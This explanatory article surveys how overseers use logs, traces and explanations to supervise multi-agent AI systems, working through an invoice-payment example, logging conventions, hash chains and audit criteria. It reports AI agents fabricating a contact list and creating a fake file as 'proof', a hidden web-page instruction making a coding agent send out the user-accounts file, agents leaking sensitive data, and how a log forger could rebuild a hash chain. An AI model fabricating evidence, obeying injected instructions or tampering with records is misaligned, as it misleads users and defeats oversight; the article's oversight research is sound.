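# Explanation-based and log-based oversight of multi-agent AI systems

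## What overseers of several AI agents need from records and explanations

Log-based and explanation-based oversight of AI agents means supervising them through stored records of what they did and explanations of why they did it. An overseer is a person, or software working on a person's behalf, who watches agents and can judge, correct or stop them. The subject draws on software engineering, auditing and explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Overseeing several agents is harder than overseeing one, mostly because the evidence about any single mistake is spread across several places.

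### Agents, and groups of them

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task in several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes the core of an agent as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, feeds the results back and sometimes holds an action until a person approves it.

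A multi-agent system has at least two agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They may interact through messages, calls in a fixed format or a folder that both can write to. Two copies of one design count as two agents because each runs with its own context (the text the model is working from). Companies rarely build such systems on purpose yet. In their mid-2026 conversations with industry, Reid and colleagues found two main exceptions: coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks, and customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist. But agents that nobody meant to connect can affect each other through a shared document or calendar.

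Take a company that has four agents pay a supplier's invoice.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | assigns the task |
| 2 | Searcher | returns an out-of-date bank account for the supplier |
| 3 | Checker | approves the account |
| 4 | Payer | pays the invoice into it |

Everything from the request to the payment is one run. The log is the stored record of what happens during runs. If each entry for a run points to the event that caused it, the linked entries form a trace.

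### Why the fault is hard to find

The wrong account number came in at step 2, but the company notices the problem only at step 4, when the money has gone to the wrong place. The gap can be longer than that. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) sketches a case in which an agent misreads something, the misreading narrows its reasoning two steps later and its choice of tool two steps after that, and the run fails only at the seventh step. An overseer who looked only at that last step would learn very little about why the run failed.

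Each agent also has a partial view. The Payer receives an account number and an approval but may have no information about where the number came from, and the Searcher may have none about what the Payer did with it. Reid and colleagues treat this as a risk factor in its own right, because no single record then shows everything that happened.

Information gets lost at handoffs, the points where one agent passes work to another, even when every agent behaves sensibly. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that forwards a contractor's travel request as a plain sentence. The booking agent usually serves executives at head office, so it fills the gaps with assumptions that suit them and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made it stop and ask. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which miscoordination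 between agents accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. In the invoice run, if the Searcher passes on the account number without the record's date, the Checker loses the one detail that could have alerted it. Handoffs can also help investigators, and *CoLFA* (2026), a method for locating faults, uses handoff records as clues to where an error entered.

Agents can pass on false information through a shared file as well as a message. In mid-2025, several agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. o3 told Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was no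 list.

Logs are even harder to interpret when many agents act at once. If the company pays hundreds of invoices in parallel, neighbouring log entries may belong to different payments, and their order no longer shows which event led to which. Zhu and colleagues note that an investigator may struggle even to tell which request failed, or whether the cause was a bad decision or a shortage of shared resources. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls manual fault-finding inefficient and unscalable as runs grow longer.

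Suppose, however, that the log is complete and somebody has read all of it. Identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run goes by the name of failure attribution, and *BLADE* (2026), another method for the task, starts from the observation that finding a wrong decision does not yet show that this decision caused the failure. Researchers do not define the responsible step in the same way. *CoLFA* looks for the earliest erroneous step that plays a decisive role in the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for failure attribution, looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

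$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation of the run after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

The responsible agent is then whichever one acted at step $t^*$.

These definitions can give different answers for the invoice. Under the first, the fault lies with the Searcher, which introduced the wrong account. Under the second, failure was not yet inevitable at step 2 if the Checker could still have rejected the account. It became inevitable at step 3 if the Payer pays whatever has an approval, and at step 4 if the Payer could have refused. The same log can therefore support blaming any of three agents. An overseer who uses an attribution tool to identify the agent at fault should ask which definition the tool used.

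Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways attribution can fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm resulted from many individually reasonable actions. They regard the first two as record-keeping problems. That seems too optimistic about the second, because even a perfect log of the invoice run would not settle whether Searcher's, Checker's or Payer's step was decisive. When there is no decisive step, they hold the participating agents jointly responsible. Theorists have proposed rules for dividing such a joint result among contributors. The best known is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join.

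### Logs, influence scores and explanations in words

People use "explanation" for quite different materials, and an overseer needs to keep them apart.

A log records what happened. It can show that the Checker received an account number and returned an approval, but not which parts of the input led the model to approve. Feature attribution addresses this by giving each part of an input a score for how much it influenced the output. The scores might show, for example, that the supplier's name strongly influenced the approval and that the date of the record had almost no effect. An explanation in words gives a reason, such as that the account matched the supplier's file. It is the easiest of these materials to read but also the easiest to get wrong, because fluent text can state a reason that had no part in the decision.

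Having both explanations and logs does not automatically give overseers a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues imagine an investigator with a map of the pixels that mattered to an image model, a set of weights over the words that mattered to a language model, and a log of tool calls. These have no common unit, so the investigator cannot compare them directly to learn whether the failure began with poor attention or a poor choice of tool. *From Features to Actions* (2026) directly compared attribution scores with checks grounded in traces. It found that the scores could not reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, but the checks could locate them.

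An explanation in words can come from the agent itself or from separate software that writes it afterwards from the trace. The agent's own explanations include its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, which need not match what drove the behaviour. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) built a system of the second kind, described in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. It splits a task into requirements and checks, step by step, whether the agent acted as though each requirement was met and whether the trace contains evidence that it was. Every positive entry in the resulting structured report must point to a place in the trace. The system then turns the report into a short narrative for the user and keeps the raw trace available.

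This makes checking easier, but it would not ensure that the invoice was paid correctly. The account must belong to the supplier. The Checker acted as though that was settled, and the Searcher's result looks like evidence for it. But if the supplier record itself was wrong, an explanation could match the trace at every point and the payment would still be wrong. Vineis and colleagues state that their framework does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

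The kind of transparency needed also depends on who is asking. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability" only for insight into a model's internal mechanisms, which mainly developers want, and "explainability" for reasons that make sense to the people affected. They use "auditability" for support in verifying what happened. A supplier waiting to be paid wants an explanation it can understand, but an auditor should not rely on that explanation without verifying what happened.

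### Accountability after the act, control before it

Records and explanations serve two purposes, accountability and control, which make different demands on them. Accountability means being able to establish whether rules were kept and who must answer for a breach. Control means preventing, halting or correcting an action. Even an excellent log that is first read the next morning supports accountability for the invoice payment but cannot stop it. Control has to happen before step 4, using whatever information is available by then.

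In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that systems need audit records even when they block harmful actions. They are responding to the objection that blocking matters more than auditing later, and they agree that blocking matters a great deal. But actions that the system allowed still need a trace, and when a person overrides a block, somebody may later need to know who did so. The same software can also serve both purposes, for example by checking a payment before it goes out and writing a record at the same moment.

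Overseers who can see a problem may still be unable to stop it. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to have the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools or roll back actions, because otherwise they can approve but not meaningfully intervene. The companion report on agentic risk in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise has separate principles for auditability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

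For the backward-looking side, Nian and colleagues separate three words that people often run together:

- **Accountability** is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations.
- **Auditability** is a property of the system. It produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
- **Auditing** is the process of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

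*Auditable Agents* argues that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. It breaks auditability into five dimensions, including whether an auditor can reconstruct the actions from the record and whether anyone could have tampered with it. Stated this generally, the claim is close to true by definition. In practice, it means that a company has to decide what to log before it knows which actions will go wrong, because an auditor can use only evidence that was recorded and still survives. This is a position paper, and its authors acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

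In one of their examples, Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, B uses an outside component to call a service, and the log contains only B's call. Overseers can then see which agent made the call but not the chain of delegation behind it. Similarly, an invoice log that held only the transfer would leave the Payer as the sole suspect. Even a record of the full chain identifies only software, so someone must also be able to connect each agent to a person or organisation that answers for it. Reid and colleagues note that this fails when several people's agents act through one shared account.

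### Where the subject came from

The idea of explaining decisions that involve several agents predates today's language-model agents. An early paper, *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019), considers systems that make one decision for many parties with conflicting wishes, rather than focusing on finding faults. In its example, a ridesharing app proposes that Bob share a taxi with Alice for \$25 and drops Alice off first. Bob may be annoyed, so the app could tell him that her stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, while the reverse order would add 15 to hers, or that sharing saves him \$10. It could also tell him that Alice teaches at 8 am, but that would disclose personal information about her.

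Kraus and colleagues aimed to satisfy users and proposed learning which explanation would do so best. This is the wrong way to choose explanations for an overseer, because even if all the candidates are true, the most pleasing one may omit the mistake. Two of their observations still apply to oversight. The amount of irrelevant information grows with the number of agents, and explaining one party's outcome can expose another party's data. Further research took time to follow. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) took up their proposal for agents that learn by trial and error, and remarked that most existing methods still addressed a single agent.

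*Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the overseer's problem. It describes a cash machine in which a user agent collects the amount a customer types and a parser agent converts the text into a number. If the customer types "one hundred", the parser fails. It can explain that it found a letter where it expected a digit, which is correct but almost useless, because the parser has no information about where the text came from or what the number was for. The user agent has that information, so if the parser reports the fault to it, the user agent can work out what went wrong and ask the customer to type the amount again.

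They conclude that a good explanation in a distributed system presupposes accountability, by which they mean a standing relationship in which an account-taker may legitimately ask about a process and an account-giver must answer. The account-giver must also control the process and be aware of the situation. In a follow-up, *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (2021), the same group developed this into a way of passing on feedback when an agent fails.

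The argument rests on a worked example, not measurements, but it fits the invoice run well. If an overseer asks the Payer why it paid that account, the true answer is that the Checker had approved it. The Checker can truthfully answer that the account matched what the Searcher supplied. Neither answer leads the overseer to the old supplier record. An agent's explanation may also be false, because a language model generates it as new text, whereas the cash machine's parser reports an error that really occurred in its program.

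### What an overseer would ask about the invoice

Some questions can wait until after the payment:

- What did each agent do, in what order, and with what inputs and results?
- Did anything happen between the four steps that the log leaves out, such as a rejected first attempt or a retry?
- Did the run comply with the company's payment rules, and does the record contain enough to decide that?
- Where did the old account number come from, and which agents had the information to notice that it was old?
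- What did the Checker actually check? *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), a paper on how agent systems should present their work, asks designers to label which agent performed each step, and to keep users from mistaking coordination for validation. A Checker that only compares the number with the Searcher's message has confirmed a handoff and has not validated the account.
- Would the payment have gone to the right account if the Searcher had used a current record, or if the Checker had refused?
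- Do the reasons the agents gave match what drove their actions?
- Which person or organisation answers for each agent?
- Could anyone have changed the record since?

Others are only useful if they have an answer before the Payer acts:

- What information available at step 3 would have shown that the account was out of date?
- Who, or what software, could have held the payment on the strength of it, and did they have the authority and the time to do so?

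## How the activity of agents is recorded

Before a company can use a log to answer the questions about the invoice, it has to choose at which points software writes a record, what each record contains and where the recording code sits. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared logging systems on these three choices.

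### Where, what and how to record

A log can cover a run at several levels. A run-level record links everything the four agents did for one invoice. A call record shows each call to a model or tool, such as the Searcher's query to the supplier database. A message record shows what one agent passed to another. A company that logs only the calls can see that the Searcher queried the database and that the Payer made a transfer, but it has to guess whether the Payer used the Searcher's answer.

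Times, costs and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) take up little space in a log. But they would show only that the Checker ran for two seconds and cost a fraction of a cent. Without the inputs and results, nobody can tell which account it approved, and software that searches logs for faults becomes less accurate.

An investigator also needs to know the agent's identity, its state, its relations to the other agents, and the permissions under which it acted. Wang and colleagues require the log to contain the information that determined whether the action was allowed, not just the agent's name. For the Payer, that might be a limit of \$5,000 per transfer and the name of the manager who set it.

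Reasoning is harder to record because software can only store what the model writes out. When the model writes no reasoning, some tools construct it afterwards. Watson, one of the systems in the survey, infers possible reasons from an agent's inputs and outputs. These are guesses about why the Checker approved the account, and an overseer should keep them separate from what the Checker wrote.

Developers can put the recording code inside the agent software, where it has access to the agent's name, task and plan, or they can intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway that every payment order must pass through. Interception works even on software they cannot modify, but an intercepted order may show only that some program requested a bank transfer.

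### The invoice run, record by record

Suppose the company logs at all of these levels. Every record below has the trace identifier 7c1e, which marks it as part of this run. A record's parent is the record of whatever started the operation.

| Record | Parent | Agent and operation | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Planner starts | Pay the supplier's invoice | Done |
| 2 | 1 | Searcher starts | Find the supplier's account | Account ending 4417 |
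| 3 | 2 | Searcher queries the database | Supplier's name | Account ending 4417, last updated in 2021 |
| 4 | 1 | Checker starts | Supplier's name, account ending 4417 | Approved |
| 5 | 4 | Checker calls its model | The same, with instructions | "Matches the search result" |
| 6 | 1 | Payer starts | Pay the approved account ending 4417 | Done |
| 7 | 6 | Payer orders the transfer | Account ending 4417, \$1,840 | Bank's confirmation |

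Records 2 and 3 show that the database gave the Searcher the year 2021, but the Searcher left it out of its result, so the Checker never had it. This answers one of the overseer's questions.

The parent link in record 6 points to the Planner because the Planner started the Payer. It doesn't show that the Payer relied on the Checker's approval, which an investigator has to infer from the number 4417 appearing in both places. Nian and colleagues regard this gap as structural, because a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. A developer could add a field listing the earlier records each agent received, but that still wouldn't show which of them affected the model's decision.

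### OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary

If the Searcher and the Payer come from different vendors, their records fit into one trace only if both vendors use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for the records of running software and has been extending them to AI models and agents. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation from start to finish, so each row of the table would be a span.

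OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations for creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. Record 2 would be named `invoke_agent Searcher`, with fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model and the number of tokens. For record 5, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* prescribe a name consisting of the operation followed by the model, such as `chat gpt-4`. The conventions also distinguish agents that run inside the calling program from agents on a remote service.

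The conventions class the chat history and the system instructions as "Opt-In", so software leaves them out unless somebody turns them on. This default is understandable, because messages are bulky and often contain private data. But a company that followed the conventions and kept this default would learn from record 4 that the Checker ran without an error, and would not find the messages showing which account it looked at.

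The format is also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new operations for workflows, a count of reasoning tokens and conventions for MCP, a protocol through which agents connect to tools. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the move. The conventions still had the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Field names can therefore change. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the system with one for the provider, so an auditor who searches old logs for the new name will miss entries recorded under the old one. This matters more where the law requires a company to keep its logs for a long time.

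Auditors would still have some work to do even with a finished standard. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. For example, two vendors could both fill in a result field, one with the full database entry and the other with a summary that omits the date.

### Recording from inside the software

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that adds recording code to an agent without changing the agent's own program. The package replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper. On each call, the wrapper records the start, runs the original function, and then records the result and the time taken. If the function fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it did before.

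The package keeps three kinds of record:

- Operational records cover the agent's function calls, with summaries of their inputs and results and their duration.
- Cognitive records cover exchanges with the model, including prompts, answers, plans and any reasoning text that the package can find by its markers.
- Contextual records cover dealings with outside systems such as websites, databases and files.

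All the records share a common envelope, which contains a unique identifier, the kind of record, the trace and span identifiers, and the time in UTC. In the invoice run, the Checker's start would produce an operational record, its statement "Matches the search result" would produce a cognitive record, and the Searcher's database query would produce a contextual record. An investigator could see all three records in one trace.

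AlSayyad and colleagues call the overhead minimal but publish no measurement of it, and they do not test whether the records help anyone find a fault. Two design choices would also worry an auditor. The operational records contain summaries, so an important detail can be lost when a record is written, as the date was. A failure in the recording code also never stops the agent, which keeps the payment system running but allows the Payer to send money without leaving a record.

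### Recording from outside

A wrapper records only what passes through the functions it wraps. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the wrapper may record that the script ran but nothing the script did. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore record agents' activity from outside the agent program. They use eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

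AgentSight collects two streams of events. The first contains the agent's exchanges with its model. These are encrypted when they travel over the network, so AgentSight reads them at functions in the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. The second contains the programs that started on the computer, the files they opened and the connections they made. AgentSight matches the streams in three ways. It tracks which programs started which others, so that a script started by the agent counts as the agent's. It links a model's answer to actions that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also searches the actions that follow for file names, web addresses or commands from the answer. A second language model reads the combined trace and looks for anything suspicious.

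Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without | With | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's claim of "less than 3%" is based on the average of 2.9%, but the figure for writing code was higher. Each task was run only three times, so small differences between these figures may be due to chance.

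In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send the computer's file of user accounts to an outside server. The AgentSight system captured the chain from the web page to the transfer and merged 521 events into 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another case, the trace showed six coding agents on one project blocking one another through locked files. Each case was a single demonstration, so neither measures how often the system would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

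Zheng and colleagues write that their three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" between a model's answer and what the computer does. That claim seems too strong. A time window is a rule of thumb, and if the Checker and a Payer for another invoice act on the same machine within half a second, their timing cannot distinguish them. The record of which program started which helps only if the agents run as separate programs.

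### Putting events in order

The seven records of the invoice run may come from four machines whose clocks disagree. Suppose the Payer's clock is three seconds slow. The Checker approves the account at 10:00:07, and the Payer orders the transfer at 10:00:09 but records it as 10:00:06. If the company sorts the log by time, the payment appears before its approval, and an auditor may report a breach that never happened.

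In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order such events without relying on clocks. An event $a$ happens before an event $b$, written $a \to b$, if one of these conditions holds:

- both occur in the same process and $a$ comes first;
- $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt;
- there is some event $c$ with $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds, the events are concurrent and have no order for the log to recover. In the invoice run, the Checker approves the account and then sends a message to the Payer, which receives it and then orders the transfer. The approval therefore happens before the transfer, whatever the clocks read.

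Programs can track this with counters. Each process adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the count to every message. On receiving a message, a process takes the larger of its own count and the attached one and adds one. If the Checker approves at 5 and sends at 6, a Payer whose counter stood at 2 records the receipt as 7 and the transfer as 8. Whenever $a \to b$, $a$ has the smaller number. But a smaller number does not imply $a \to b$, because an event numbered 3 in another invoice's run may have no connection with this transfer.

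The happens-before relation narrows down the possible causes of a mistake but doesn't identify which one was responsible. The Searcher's query happened before the transfer, but so did everything else the Searcher had done by the time it replied. The method also works only if the messages are logged. If the Searcher leaves the account number in a shared folder, the recording software has to treat writing the file as sending a message and reading it as receiving one. Otherwise the two agents' events will look concurrent even though one depended on the other.

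### Making later changes detectable

Someone with access to the log can still edit it after the run. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value, a kind of fingerprint. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry $e_i$ in the chain gets a fingerprint $h_i$ that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

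$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

A toy function makes this easy to follow by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the last four digits of the account in the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0.

| Entry | Account | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searcher returns account | 4417 | 31 × 0 + 4417 = 4417 | 429 |
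| 2. Checker approves account | 4417 | 31 × 429 + 4417 = 17,716 | 767 |
| 3. Payer pays account | 4417 | 31 × 767 + 4417 = 28,194 | 278 |

Suppose the supplier's current account ends in 9052, and someone who wants to clear the Searcher changes the first entry to that number. The fingerprint should now be 79, but the log still has 429. If the forger corrects it to 79, the second fingerprint should be 884 instead of 767. The forger can go on and recalculate the whole chain, which then ends in 914. Now everything in the log fits together again, and only somebody who kept the old final value, 278, in another place can detect the change. The same copy would expose a forger who simply deleted the last entry. (The toy function offers no real protection, since 5414 leaves the same remainder as 4417.)

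Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels. The lowest level is a log that anyone with access can alter unnoticed. The second is a log that only accepts additions, the third is a hash chain, and the highest is a log with digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without trusting the company's own system. A signature only protects a log from the date of signing. If the company signs last month's log today, the signature doesn't show whether anyone altered it before today.

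A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. All three original entries pass the check, although 4417 was the wrong account from the start. The chain would also have preserved a number that the Searcher had invented, or the empty contact list that misled the agents in the AI Village. If the software never recorded an action, the chain has no gap where the entry should be.

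### Messages between agents

Logging systems record single calls to models and tools more consistently than they record reasoning, permissions or messages between agents. Wang and colleagues base this conclusion on only 16 of the 90 studies in their survey, the ones that deal with logging itself. It applies to published research systems, and the logs that companies keep may be better or worse.

They attribute the pattern to what is easy to observe. A program can observe its own call to a tool, but to record a handoff properly it has to preserve who was involved, and how they were related, across two programs. Some systems do this, such as ReDel, which records the messages and changing relationships among agents that create further agents. Few systems combine a detailed internal view with interception at the boundary.

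In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured leaks of sensitive facts, which an overseer can miss without seeing the messages between agents. They wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. Each task came with a store of sensitive facts, typically 29, and required about three of them. A coordinating agent and a worker agent carried out the tasks with five language models, mostly from 2024, which gave 4,979 usable runs. A run counted as leaking if a fact that the task did not require appeared in the final output, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

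| Where the data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of all runs, sensitive data leaked inside the system but the final output was clean. Data leaked in 68.9% of runs overall, so an auditor who read only the outputs would miss about three in five of the leaking runs. The paper's abstract understates this by describing 41.7% as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss.

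With every model, messages leaked more often than outputs, though the size of the gap varied a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of outputs and 28.1% of messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% of outputs and 96.2% of messages. Newer models may well behave differently. It is also unclear how much attacks raised the leak rate. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the high overall rate to the half of the tasks that included an attack, because a smaller test without attacks found leaks in only 28–35% of runs. But in their breakdown of the main experiment, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack.

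Under El Yagoubi and colleagues' definition, a message between two of a company's agents can be a leak. Many people would hesitate to call it one, since the message does not leave the company. El Yagoubi and colleagues reply that data protection law requires organisations to limit internal sharing too, and that every extra copy gives an attacker another one to find. In the invoice run, the Searcher would be leaking under their definition if it sent the Checker the supplier's whole file when only the account and its date were needed.

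Logging the messages makes these leaks visible but creates another copy of the data. In a smaller test with 100 tasks per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found sensitive data in the system logs in more than 60% of cases for every model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sensitive data appeared in the logs in 85% of cases and in what the agent sent to its tools in 74%. The rate was higher in the logs because they also contained reasoning about facts that the agent then decided not to pass on.

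They also tested a filter that removed the data from messages and shared memory before it reached the other agent. In 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the task completion rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the extra failures were in tasks where the agents needed to share the data. A company using such a filter would have to make sure that it lets through data the agents need, such as the date of a supplier record.

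### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging whether a log is good enough. They base these on what an auditor's verdict must contain, with each dimension supplying one part of the verdict.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Which account the Payer paid, and how much |
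| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Whether an earlier attempt failed and someone overrode a block |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with the rules | Whether the approval met the payment rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The chain from the Payer back to whoever requested the payment |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Whether anyone could have edited the entries |

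They also propose measures for each. For actions, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Another, which they call record fidelity, is the average share of necessary details recorded for the logged actions. Suppose the relevant actions are the query, the approval and the transfer, and an auditor needs the agent, the time, the input and the result of each. A log that keeps only the agent and the time covers all three actions but has a record fidelity of one half. A company that reports only the number of actions it logs can look much better prepared for an audit than it is.

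A single missing detail can make a policy check impossible. For example, a company may have a rule that it pays only into accounts confirmed within the past year. If no log entry contains the date of the supplier record, the auditor cannot tell whether a payment complied. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if none of the relevant entries contains a field that the rule requires. They concede that the result is not deep, but it gives companies a practical reason to write the rules first and derive the contents of the log from them.

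This works only for rules that a program can check, so the framework does not cover rules that call for judgement, such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer". Nian and colleagues also do not give thresholds for how complete a log must be. When a log contains no retry, their coverage measure cannot show whether none took place or nobody recorded it. They suggest explicit entries for the start and end of each phase but treat the question as open.

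### Detecting, enforcing and recovering

Companies can work on these conditions at three points. They can examine the code for gaps before the agents go into service, enforce rules while the agents run, and recover what they can from the surviving evidence afterwards. Nian and colleagues argue that none of these is sufficient alone, and they report measurements for all three, each made with a tool they built themselves.

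The detection program, which scans code for weaknesses, reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The total may be too high, because a newer version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and automatic sorting classed 615 of those as probable false alarms. A security weakness is also only indirect evidence of a poor log. A scan of the invoice system might show that the transfer tool writes no log entry, but it would not show whether a particular payment was right.

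Enforcement is the only one of the three that serves control as well as accountability. Aegis sits between the agent's decision to call a tool and the call itself. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, which is very little compared with the seconds a model usually takes to answer.

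Speed is therefore a weak argument against checking payments before they go out, at least when a program can do the checking. If a person has to approve a payment, it is delayed until that person responds. Aegis would have stopped the invoice payment only if someone had written a rule about old accounts and the call had contained the date. Its records cover the agent that made the call but only part of the chain of delegation that led to the call.

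Recovery is for cases when the log is missing or separated from the output, for example because somebody pasted an agent's answer into an email. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly shifts each agent's word choices in a pattern that the holder of a key can detect later. With four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the tokens in a text to the right agent. When they removed all agent identifiers, it still scored 21.5–24.5%, while the methods they compared it with scored at most 4.2%. The second result is hard to interpret. Blind guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure is stricter than a simple choice among agents.

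The method works only if the company built the pattern in beforehand, and it shows only which agent wrote each passage and the order of the passages. It could show that the Checker wrote the approval, but it could not recover the date of the supplier record.

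## What theory says about dividing responsibility among agents

A company that knows exactly what each agent did still has to decide how much of the lost payment to attribute to each one. Game theory provides a rule for dividing a joint result into shares, and research on causation provides a measure of how close each action came to deciding the outcome. The two methods give different answers for the invoice run, and neither determines whether an agent was at fault.

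### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages what an agent adds over all orders of joining. If $v(S)$ is the result that a group $S$ achieves, the share of agent $i$ among $n$ agents is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all groups $S$ without $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of agents in the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Shapley's rule is the only one with all four of these properties:

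- The shares add up to the result of the whole group.
- Two agents that add the same to every group get equal shares.
- An agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If one adds two results together, such as the scores for two invoices, each agent's share of the total is the sum of its two separate shares.

For the invoice, we keep the Planner fixed and set $v$ to 1 if the company pays the right account and 0 otherwise. For $v$ to be 1, the Payer and at least one of the Searcher and the Checker must work properly. The Checker looks up the current account itself when it works properly and otherwise approves whatever it receives. The three agents can join in six orders.

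| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival secures the right payment |
|---|---|
| Searcher, Checker, Payer | Payer |
| Searcher, Payer, Checker | Payer |
| Checker, Searcher, Payer | Payer |
| Checker, Payer, Searcher | Payer |
| Payer, Searcher, Checker | Searcher |
| Payer, Checker, Searcher | Checker |

The Payer therefore gets 4/6, and the Searcher and the Checker get 1/6 each. But the Payer was the only agent that made no mistake in the run that lost the money. Its share is large because no other agent can do its job, while the Searcher and the Checker can each do the other's. The shares measure contribution rather than fault, so a company that used them to decide which agent to repair would start with the Payer.

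One could divide the loss instead. Let a group's result be 1 if the money goes to the wrong account when its agents act as they did in the run and all others act properly. The loss then needs both the Searcher's omission and the Checker's approval, so each gets 1/2 and the Payer gets nothing. That looks much better, but the company must first decide what counts as acting properly, and the formula only divides the loss according to that judgement about fault. If the company holds that a Payer should refuse any account without a date, the loss needs three mistakes and each agent gets 1/3.

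The shares also depend on what it means for an agent to be absent. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, replace absent agents with a fixed baseline, such as an agent that does nothing. In the earlier calculation for the right payment, if an absent Checker approves nothing and the Payer pays only approved accounts, the Searcher and the Payer can achieve nothing without the Checker. The Checker and the Payer then get 1/2 each, and the Searcher's share falls from 1/6 to zero, although none of the agents has changed.

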